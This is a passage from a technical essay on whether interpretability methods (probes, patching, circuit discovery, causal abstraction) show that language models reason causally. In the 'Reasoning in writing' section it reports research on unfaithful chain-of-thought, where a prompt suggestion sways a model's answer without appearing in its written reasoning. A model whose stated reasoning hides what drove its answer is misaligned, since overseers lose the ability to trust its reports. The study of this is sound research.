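The probe also depends heavily on wording. Separate probes were trained on five rephrased versions of the original questions, including one in Chinese. Every probe scored at least 0.95 on its own version but averaged only 0.672 on the others. The best evidence for a more general signal is that a probe trained on CLadder scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of CounterBench questions, which use made-up names. Those scores came from layer 24, the best of the layers tried. At layer 16, they were 0.506 and 0.606.

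Changing the question greatly affected the models' answers. Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly between "c → e" and "e → c" 98.8% of the time, but was right only 26.3% of the time when asked whether c caused e. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model has trouble expressing its answer as a plain "yes" or "no", but the two questions differ in meaning. If smoking prevents lung cancer, the arrow runs from smoking to cancer, yet many people would say "no" if asked whether smoking causes cancer. The model also scored below 40% when choosing between "A. Yes, c causes e" and "B. No, c does not cause e", so a multiple-choice format doesn't help by itself.

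### Testing whether the model uses the signal

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places probing at Pearl's level of association and activation patching at his level of intervention. It argues that researchers often describe patching results as counterfactual without the structural model that a counterfactual requires.

Ding and Zhang tried three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B, all at layer 27, which they identify as its last transformer block.

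**Erasing a direction.** They found the direction along which the activations for a commonsense question and its reversed copy differed most, then removed it. This reduced the difference between the model's next-token probabilities for the two versions, measured by KL divergence, by 96.3%. Removing a direction derived from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%.

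The drop shows that the direction affects the output, but a large drop was likely because the researchers had chosen the direction for the difference between paired activations along it, and only the output step comes after layer 27. They also tried LEACE, a method that removes all the information a linear probe could use to predict the label. This reduced the difference by only 21.6%, which suggests that most of it depended on something else.

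They moved the activations along the same direction, up to two standard deviations beyond the commonsense average. Accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, which chance could explain. With 80 questions, the test couldn't reliably detect changes smaller than about 10 points.

**Replacing the whole state.** One experiment took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the last token's activations with those from a commonsense question it had answered correctly.

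| Replacement activations | Right answers out of 42 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0 | 0 |
| Own, shifted by the average difference | 8 | 0.190 |
| From a random question | 13 | 0.310 |
| From a matched commonsense question | 24 | 0.571 |

Ding and Zhang take the last row as evidence that the matched activations contain enough information to correct more than half of the mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the model gave the other question's answer. The output step receives only the replaced vector, so it should produce whatever answer that vector originally led to. For yes/no questions, this answer is right whenever the two questions have the same correct answer, so a lookup table would also pass this test.

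An interchange intervention at an earlier layer would be more informative. Researchers could copy only the activations that encode the direction of a causal arrow from one story to another, then ask several questions about the second story. If the model uses that information, every answer that depends on the arrow should change and the rest should stay the same.

Language models can also answer from remembered facts instead of the facts in a prompt. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, describe a task that redefines pi as 500 and then asks for its first digit. GPT-3.5 failed to apply the new definition. In their experiments with changed facts, larger models were more likely to recall what they had learned in training. A model that fails to state a story's facts might likewise contain both those facts and the usual ones, with the usual ones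 having more influence on its answer. Finding the parts of the model that carry each set of facts and weakening them separately would test this.

### Information can be readable before it has an effect

The gap between readable and used information also appears outside causal questions. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked it during the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public copies saved at many points in training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight of those points. In one of its four groups of tasks, the target information conflicted with something the network had already learned.

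Xun measured three things:

- **How well a probe can read the information.** The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was at least 0.99 in every size by training step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.
- **How much of the information reaches the output.** The same kind of score for the model's own answers rose much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it went from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last point in training.
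- **Whether pushing activations along the probe's direction changes the answer.** In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training step, the push did no more than pushes in random directions. It made answers worse in four early cases and better in one.

A probe can read the information early in training because the prompt contains it, and even a barely trained network passes some mixture of the prompt's words from layer to layer. Researchers train the probe specifically to pick out the relevant part of this mixture. The network's later layers have to learn which parts matter from next-token prediction, which can take much longer.

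The last measurement also implies that the largest model used the information in a different form from the one the probe found. By the end of training, the model's output contained most of the information, but pushing along the probe's direction still had no clear effect.

Xun's results make it plausible that a model can finish training with information that its later layers hardly use. They don't show that this happened in Ding and Zhang's models, because they concern a lag between stages of training, on tasks that are not causal questions. Pushing in one direction at one layer is also a narrow test, and other interventions might have worked.

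### Heads that respond to content or structure

Researchers can also start with the model's components, rather than with a probe, and test which ones affect its answers. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) does this for everyday causal questions. In one prompt, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the model has to answer whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove.

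One study changed each prompt in two ways. A structural change, such as moving the soup to the stove, alters the right answer, while a content change, such as replacing one food with another, does not. The study then replaced the activations of one attention head at a time with those from the changed prompt. It called a head abstraction-sensitive if the structural change had more effect on the model's output, and content-sensitive if the content change did.

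The main model, Gemma-4-12B, had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive attention heads. Setting the outputs of the heads most sensitive to content to zero quickly weakened the match between the model's answers and those of 142 human participants. Zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened the match less than zeroing random heads. The researchers found the same pattern across 15 models, and weaker evidence of a similar pattern for the models' accuracy.

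This is evidence against the simplest version of the representation definition for these models. Changing the food should not affect an answer that depends on a causal model of the kitchen, but it strongly affected the answers of both people and models. About 79% of people correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, while fewer than 1% said so about stew. Gemma-4-12B was even more sensitive to such changes.

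However, the measure favours content-sensitive heads. Matching people's answers includes matching their mistakes, and people were right only 71% of the time. Gemma-4-12B matched them best and was right 61% of the time on questions with two options. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may deprive later, abstraction-sensitive heads of information about which objects are involved. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect the best models, and they draw no firm conclusion about whether those models use abstract causal models.

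In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined attention in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat as it answered causal questions. They wrote 400 three-step causal chains in matching English and Chinese versions and asked the model to name the final result of each. In one chain, a toaster heats, the bread toasts, and then the aroma spreads.

The model attended more to subjects and words like "once" and "if" in Chinese, and more to verbs and words like "then" and "therefore" in English. It did worse when a chain started with the final effect and worked backwards, especially in Chinese, where this order is less common. When it answered correctly, its activations for the two languages were similar.

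The similarity suggests that the model forms a representation that doesn't depend on the language. But attention patterns and similarity are evidence of association, so they don't show which heads are necessary for the answer. In the forward chains, the final result is always the last event, so a model could find it by position without representing what causes what. The poorer results on reversed chains are consistent with the model using position in this way.

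Research on deduction shows what a more complete test could look like. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, split each step of a written proof into three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. For each decision, they made pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant fact or rule. They measured how strongly the model preferred the first prompt's correct token over the second's, then copied heads from the first run into the second:

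share restored = (preference after copying − preference in second run) / (preference in first run − preference in second run)

If the preference is 4 in the first run, −2 in the second and 2.8 after copying, the heads restore 4.8 of the 6-point difference between the runs, or 80% of the original behaviour. About 3% of all heads were enough to restore most of the behaviour at each decision. Removing these heads ruined the model's logic, though it still wrote answers in the right format. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

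A causal version could test how a model decides whether to average over Z. Researchers could write two prompts that differ only in whether Z is a common cause of X and Y or an effect of Y. The adjustment formula calls for averaging over Z in the first case but not in the second. If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other switches the model's decision, that head would be a good candidate for part of a causal inference algorithm, though other heads might be able to do the same thing.

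### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar questions

The main practical argument for internal evidence is that it can help predict when a model will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had proposed an algorithm that compares the price with each limit and then combines the results.

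Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. On familiar questions that the model answers correctly, use distributed alignment search to find the activations that hold a key variable, such as the result of one comparison.
2. Run the model on a new question and copy those activations into runs on familiar questions.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answers that the algorithm predicts from the copied value. If it usually does, predict that its answer to the new question is right.

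The method assumes a model is more likely to be right if it is still using the mechanism that worked before. It doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new question.

Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's confidence and with a probe that they had trained to recognise right and wrong answers. They then changed the format of the currency, which should not affect the comparison of prices. The scores below again give the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one:

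| Method | Familiar format | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was best on familiar questions but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the format changed. It had probably learned signs of success that were common in the original prompts but not part of the mechanism. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten unfamiliar settings across the five tasks.

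The method depends on knowing the right mechanism. In a general-knowledge test, the researchers knew only a small part of how the model chose its answers. When they added distracting text, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, only slightly better than the model's confidence at 0.77. In an instruction-following task, confidence did better when the prompt was longer.

High interchange-intervention accuracy usually went with better predictions, but some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer and did not predict well whether it would be right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it later makes a mistake.

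None of the five tasks involves causal questions, so the method's value for causal reasoning is still untested. Suppose researchers had found where a model stores the coin's probability of heads after somebody forces the gauge. They could then ask the model about an unfamiliar drug and check whether it had computed the corresponding probability for patients with a certain symptom. If it had not, a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model could answer the next question about the drug correctly.

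### Reasoning in writing

Most of these measurements concern answers that a model gives immediately, but leading models often write out their reasoning first, which can greatly improve their answers. In one of Ding and Zhang's tests, Qwen2.5-7B was right 11% of the time when it answered directly and 79% of the time after seeing examples with written steps. The examples also taught it a general rule, and the right answer was always "yes", so better reasoning may explain only part of the improvement.

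A model may produce a written answer without using the parts of the network that produce a direct answer. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. The models saw two pictures that shared a pattern, such as small, large, small. They then had to choose between a picture that repeated the pattern with new shapes and one that reused the original shapes but broke the pattern.

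The researchers identified the heads in Gemma-4-26B that had most influence on choosing the pattern, then set their outputs to zero:

| Heads removed | Chose the pattern directly | Chose it after writing out steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
| Strongest three | 50% | 100% |

Without the three heads, the model did no better than chance when it answered directly, but it still chose the pattern every time when it wrote out its steps. In similar written answers, models named the pattern the first two pictures shared and then looked for it in the others. The written words may therefore have supplied information that the heads had to carry when the model answered directly.

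Each condition had only 60 trials, and the task doesn't involve causes. But studies of causal reasoning could run into the same problem. Researchers might remove the heads that a model needs to answer a question about the coin directly, and see the model fail. The same model might still get the right answer by writing down the coin's probabilities and applying the adjustment formula line by line. To test the computation definition for written answers, researchers have to count the text the model writes as part of the computation.

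A model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its answer, even though it seems to lay out the steps. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studied how a suggestion in the prompt influences two models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The suggestion could change how a model justified its answer, or even the answer, without appearing in the written reasoning.

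Im and colleagues kept the response fixed to avoid differences caused only by random sampling. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream so that a model given one prompt would assign that response the same probabilities as it would given another prompt. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through activations at the question and at filler tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also give the model a fixed text when they test individual decisions in a proof. Fixing the text makes experiments easier to compare, but it can't show how an early change would have altered the rest of the reasoning.

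Circuit tracing gives a more detailed view of a single step. Researchers first build a replacement model, which approximates the network's feedforward blocks with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph with arrows from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the possible next tokens. Each arrow's weight measures how much one part contributes to another. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026), which describes this method, applies it to selected tokens in written reasoning, while Jin and Harrasse use it to study how models process different languages.

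For the question about forcing the gauge, such a graph might include one feature for the coin's probability and another for the word "forces". These features would suggest variables to test, but the graph shows only within-model causality on one prompt. Researchers would still have to change the features in the original network and check whether its answers to other causal questions changed as an algorithm predicts.

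### How large the models are

The models that researchers have examined in this way are mostly small enough to run on a few specialised chips:

| Study | Main model in the internal tests | Parameters | Causal questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | 1.8 billion | Yes |
| Ding and Zhang | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion (probes up to 72 billion) | Yes |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | Gemma-4-12B | 12 billion | Yes |
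| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | No |
| Xun | Pythia | 0.16 to 12 billion | No |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B | 26 billion | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, and they generally don't disclose how many parameters those models have. The Qwen2.5 models were close to chance on Ding and Zhang's direct yes/no questions, while GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, scored about 95% on CLadder questions that contradict common sense. The scores are not directly comparable because the question sets and answering conditions differ, but if Qwen2.5 fails to state answers it represents internally, that is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 does the same. Only OpenAI, or outside researchers with access to GPT-5.5's activations, could test whether it does.

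## Whether a network matches only one algorithm

Full access to a model's activations is not enough to determine which algorithm it uses. Carrying over the coin's probabilities distinguishes the lookup network from the adjusting network only if researchers agree on which part of the activations holds those probabilities. If the alignment map is unrestricted, they can "find" the probabilities in the lookup network too, and that network then passes every test for the adjustment formula.

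### A theorem that matches any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this happens very generally. Take any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves the same task. Under their assumptions, some alignment map makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, so every interchange intervention gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. They assume that:

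- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. All finite texts meet this condition.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

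These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the condition about different activations, if we ignore rounding. The condition about outputs can fail in theory, because a language model's last step may be unable to make some tokens the most likely one, but in practice models seem able to produce all their tokens.

A map that exploits these conditions works like a lookup table. It can recognise each prompt from its activations and label those activations with the values the algorithm would compute. After a swap, it can turn the new labels into whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer.

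Suppose researchers want to "show" that the lookup network uses the adjustment formula. They reuse the two prompts that told the three algorithms apart, one with a fair coin and the answer 0.5, the other with the answer 0.75, and write this map:

| Activation | Coin's probability of heads | Lamp's probability on heads, on tails | Leftover label | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, from the fair-coin prompt | 0.5 | 1, 0 | fair-coin prompt | 0.5 |
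| b, from the other prompt | 0.7 | 0.9, 0.4 | other prompt | 0.75 |
| c, from neither prompt | 0.7 | 1, 0 | fair-coin prompt | 0.7 |
| d, from neither prompt | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | fair-coin prompt | 0.65 |

To carry the coin's probability into the fair-coin prompt, the researchers translate activation a into its labels, replace 0.5 with 0.7, and translate the result back into an activation, c. The network then outputs 0.7, as the adjustment formula predicts. But the researchers, not the network, calculated 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 when they chose c.

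When both prompts have the same coin, the swap changes nothing. The labels lead back to activation a, so the network gives its ordinary answer, which must already match the algorithm's. The assumption that the network is always right guarantees this match.

Sutter and colleagues say their proof exploits a form of "extreme overfitting", because the map needs perfect information about both the activations and the network. The proof shows that the map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples could find it.

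### Matching an algorithm to an untrained language model

Sutter and colleagues tested how far this works in practice by training maps of increasing power. An identity map leaves the activations unchanged and matches each variable to its own group of neurons. A linear map rotates the activations first, as in the original distributed alignment search. A non-linear map is a neural network that can also run backwards, and adding layers makes it more powerful.

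The first experiment used the task of comparing two pairs of objects. In a small trained network, linear maps matched the equality variables well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps matched them almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher who used only linear maps might therefore conclude that the equalities are available early and then disappear. The strongest non-linear maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

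The other main experiment tested indirect object identification, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm uses this order to choose the next name.

Non-linear maps matched this algorithm to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so they violate the theorem's assumption that the network is always right. The maps succeeded anyway because swapping in values from another prompt changes the activations and can make the network give an answer it would never give otherwise.

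Training reduced how powerful the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly before, during and after that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. In the untrained model, the map must perform nearly all of the computation itself, so the complexity of the map needed for a good match is informative even when the score is not.

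Nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map between a network and an algorithm may be. If researchers allow only linear maps, they can miss variables that the network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, even a perfect score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers had the same argument about powerful probes and never settled it.

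One result suggests a possible solution to this problem. The maps worked on new test sentences when the names had appeared in their training data, but failed when all the names were new. They had apparently learned what to do with particular names instead of finding where the model stores the names' order.

### Four ways to get more than one explanation

Simple maps do not guarantee a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested this on networks so small that a computer could go through every circuit. In the main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes xor, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers asked four questions about it and got several answers to each:

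| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network can do the task alone? | 85 different circuits, all with perfect accuracy |
| What do the neurons in a given circuit compute? | 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm matches the network? | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and groups of neurons |

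The circuits and their interpretations alone give 45,543 explanations. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in the circuit. The two algorithms also differ in substance, since one checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, while the other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. The researchers counted 56 ways to write xor with gates of this kind, so testing more of them might have found more matches.

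They then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits for these networks.

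Some of this ambiguity arises because the task is so simple. Apart from a little random noise, xor has only four possible inputs, so a proposed variable has to be right in only four cases. A question about coins and lamps can contain thousands of combinations of numbers, so it would rule out far more candidates. In line with this, the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four gates at once. But the problem also occurs beyond logic gates. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

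### Two inputs that are always equal

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes an even simpler failure. It argues that if a network has two inputs that are always equal, and only one affects its output, a causal abstraction can represent the wrong one as the cause.

Suppose a network receives readings from two gauges that always agree. It copies the left gauge's reading into an activation, h, and outputs h, ignoring the right gauge. Now suppose we match h to the variable A in an algorithm that sets A to the right gauge's reading and outputs A. The algorithm gives the correct output for every allowed input. It also correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on h, because changing h changes the output just as changing A does. But the algorithm has the wrong source for h, so it would predict the wrong output if the gauges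 ever disagreed.

The post argues that interpretability is supposed to reveal how a network works, which should help us predict what it will do with new inputs. It therefore rejects the view that the two descriptions are equally good as long as the gauges agree.

In the comments, one reader argued that the difficulty affects every causal model, because for any finite set of tested inputs we can invent a network that behaves as the model predicts on all of them but not on the next one. The post's author agreed and said that researchers should work out which assumptions would exclude such cases. Another commenter defended explanations that hold only for some inputs, since networks do learn mechanisms that usually work but fail on rare examples. This commenter suggested adding the condition "the two inputs are equal" to the explanation. The author accepted that the condition would make the predictions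 correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

The author is right about that, but this particular error is easy to find because researchers who have the network can give it unequal gauges, even if its training data never contained any. The abstraction counts as valid in the post because the post's definition covers only interventions on intermediate variables, not changes to one input alone.

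The original example of the coin, the gauge and the lamp has the same problem. The lamp copies the coin, so the coin's probability of heads always equals the answer to the question about the lamp. Swapping one would therefore have the same effect as swapping the other. A lamp that lights with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.4 on tails avoids this problem because the two numbers usually differ.

### Many circuits for one task

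Three studies from 2026 show that circuits in pretrained language models are not unique either, though the researchers disagree about what this means. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They searched for a circuit that could do the task with Juana and Kristi when every connection outside the circuit was set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections.

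This produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both output the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. That is close to the overlap expected by chance. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

Chen and colleagues also explain mathematically why this should happen. Their proof assumes that each connection adds a small amount to the evidence for the right name and that these amounts sum, at least approximately. Even 20 connections can be combined in more than a million ways, so many combinations add up to nearly the same total. If the total only has to be high enough to favor one name over the other, many of them will give the same answer.

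Their conclusion that the model contains many competing mechanisms without an essential core looks too strong given some of their own results. The 11 shared connections were enough for more than 90% accuracy. A path of just three connections, from the input through the first feedforward block and one late attention head to the output, was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model had almost no effect, but removing any two cut accuracy from 100% to about 31%, so the three matter as a group even though none is essential alone. When the researchers barred all three from the search, they found good circuits only after splitting the task into its two sentence patterns.

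Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They studied how models continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for the apparent difference in how the model copies rare and common tokens. The circuits for the two kinds of token had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common tokens also worked.

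To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In these models, the method found circuits that differed in both function and structure. Their negative result does not rule out very small differences, or differences at particular token positions or in features within one component.

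Both groups agree that researchers should not call the first circuit they find *the* circuit for a task. They disagree partly because Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits with little overlap, while Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search and then tested whether the results were interchangeable. Circuits with different connections can also run the same algorithm. The evidence for competing mechanisms in GPT-2 is mostly about which connections are sufficient, and it doesn't show that the circuits go through different steps.

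The scores used to choose between circuits can also be unreliable. To test a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, point out that the circuit then runs under unusual conditions. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size across four tasks in pretrained language models and four common search methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better standard score was worse at reproducing the full model's answers on new prompts.

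They then took 100 of these errors that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the score then ranked the better circuit first, so the rest of the network had contributed to the error. Their measure of which circuit is better is imperfect because it also replaces outside signals, using activations from other prompts.

Replacing activations with zeros can be especially disruptive. In one experiment with circuits for comparing years, the share of wrong preferences was 4.4% when the replacements were activations from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. Chen and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuits with everything else set to zero, so a circuit that can do the task in that test may not be what does it when the whole network is running.

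### Restricting the maps and testing new inputs

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This usually rules out the trick map for the lookup network, because a rotation cannot send each combination of labels to a separately chosen activation. Linear maps also make sense because a later layer can easily use information that lies along a straight line. But Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction only when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

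*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network does in new cases. On this view, the lookup network does implement the adjustment formula under the trick map, in a minimal sense, because the map gives researchers perfect control over the network's answers. The paper compares the theorem to theorems used to infer a world model from an agent's behaviour, which also guarantee that a match exists without limiting how complicated it may be.

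In the paper's example, the task is to compare two pairs of objects. One system computes whether the two objects in each pair match and then compares the results. Another computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. An unrestricted map can translate between the two systems, because the final answer and the first pair's status together determine the second pair's status. But to change only the first pair's status in the single-step system, researchers would also have to rewrite the rule for the final answer.

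A child who has learned the task with shapes and faces might next see two arrows as the second pair. If the child compares each pair separately, they only need to recognise whether the arrows match, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. A child who goes straight from four familiar objects to an answer may not know how to respond. An explanation that passes this kind of test probably describes variables the system itself relies on. The map that failed on new names would also fail this kind of test. This approach also fits the evidence that linear maps can help predict a language model's mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

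New inputs have to differ from the old ones in a relevant way, though. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences with old names, so a random split into training and test data would have missed the problem. As the comment on the equal-inputs puzzle showed, no finite set of tests can exclude a network that changes its behaviour on the next input. Researchers should therefore say which inputs an explanation covers and look for failures on inputs just outside that set.

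*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also considers preferring the simplest explanation, but finds that this would not have singled one out in its experiments. It questions dismissing a completely different candidate because it has one extra node. It suggests that a more promising approach is to combine several criteria, such as whether an explanation accounts for the parts of the network it leaves out. Combining criteria would remove some candidates, but only if the criteria fail in different ways. Geng and colleagues found thousands of pairs of circuits in which the worse circuit did better on three different scores, because all three came from the same altered runs.

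### Error bounds and levels of evidence

A high score may also just be luck if it comes from a small number of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides error bounds for such scores. If researchers decide in advance to test n randomly chosen swaps, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured share of successes differs from the true share by no more than

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

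For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this bound is about 4.3 percentage points. Researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when they like them, which makes the bound invalid. Asiaee therefore gives other bounds that hold however often researchers check, even if they concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail.

The bounds apply only to a stated mix of inputs and interventions, and the mix can matter a lot. In one test, Asiaee simplified a network for reading handwritten digits, keeping half the neurons in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

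In GPT-2, the method certified that a circuit of three attention heads and a circuit of 13 heads each recover, on average, at least 95% of the model's behaviour on the task with two names. These results can both be true, so they don't establish which circuit is the mechanism. Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating a score but doesn't determine whether the proposed abstraction captures the right causal structure.

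*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* deals with that second problem by limiting what researchers may claim. For example, if a probe predicts a language model's refusals from a layer's activations, researchers may say that the information is readable there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that this intervention works under the tested conditions. They may not conclude from either result that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get around it.

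The paper also recommends that researchers describe the equivalence class of their result, meaning all the hypotheses that their evidence can't distinguish. For the xor network, they should report that it matches at least these two algorithms, because the experiment doesn't show that it uses the first. Describing the class makes claims more accurate, but only another experiment can make the class smaller.

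### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some people think that if two explanations both predict what a network will do and both let us control it, we don't need to choose between them and can use whichever is more convenient. Physicists do this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. Defenders of distributed alignment search argued similarly when critics objected that its swaps may work through normally dormant parts of a network. One of their replies was that the resulting explanations still let us predict and control the network's behaviour.

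Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a network which has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of its internal computations, and that researchers should extract it. They call this the ur-explanation and hold that it is unique. An account is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, but *explanatorily* faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer.

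This captures what seems wrong with the trick map, which describes calculations that the lookup network never performs. But checking whether an algorithm's steps match a network's activations requires a map between them, and the theorem shows that the match is trivial if any map is allowed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore still need to restrict the maps. They also acknowledge that some networks just memorise answers or combine unreliable rules of thumb. They hope that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise, but they call this a conjecture.

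The pragmatic view also has a weakness, because the trick map gives perfect control only over cases its makers have already worked out. To predict the network's output for a new drug, we need an explanation that doesn't depend on already knowing that output, and most of the competing explanations would probably not meet this requirement.

To decide whether a network reasons causally, we need to know whether every explanation that survives the tests is an algorithm for causal inference. If a table of stored answers also survives, the question is still open. But we don't need to narrow the explanations down to one. It doesn't matter which of several redundant attention heads carries the coin's probability, and it matters little whether the network uses the adjustment formula or the more detailed simulation, since both are algorithms for causal inference.

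### Separating the table from the adjustment formula

Suppose researchers have trained a map on prompts about coins and lamps, and swapping the coin's probability gives the answers that the adjustment formula predicts. The network could still be a lookup network with a trick map, but a few further experiments would make that explanation much harder to defend.

The researchers could also keep the old map fixed and test it on a different story. They could use it to read off the probability from a prompt about an illness that affects 37% of patients, then insert that value as the probability of heads in a prompt where the lamp lights with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.4 on tails. The formula predicts that the lamp lights with probability 0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.585. A trick map would need an entry for this combination. If all three probabilities can be any whole percentage, there are about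 a million combinations, so the researchers could easily test ones that weren't used to train the map.

A language model's activations for the description of the coin can't depend on a question that comes later, so the researchers can swap the coin's probability there once and then ask several different questions. Suppose the original description has a fair coin, a gauge that matches the coin 80% of the time, and a lamp that lights with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.4 on tails. The other description has a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, a gauge that is right 90% of the time, and a lamp that lights with probability 0.6 on heads and 0.2 on tails.

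| Question | Before the swap | Only the coin's probability changes | The whole table entry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is heads? | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| How likely is the lamp to be lit if somebody forces the gauge to 1? | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| How likely is the lamp to be lit if somebody forces the coin to heads? | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The gauge shows 1. How likely is heads? | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

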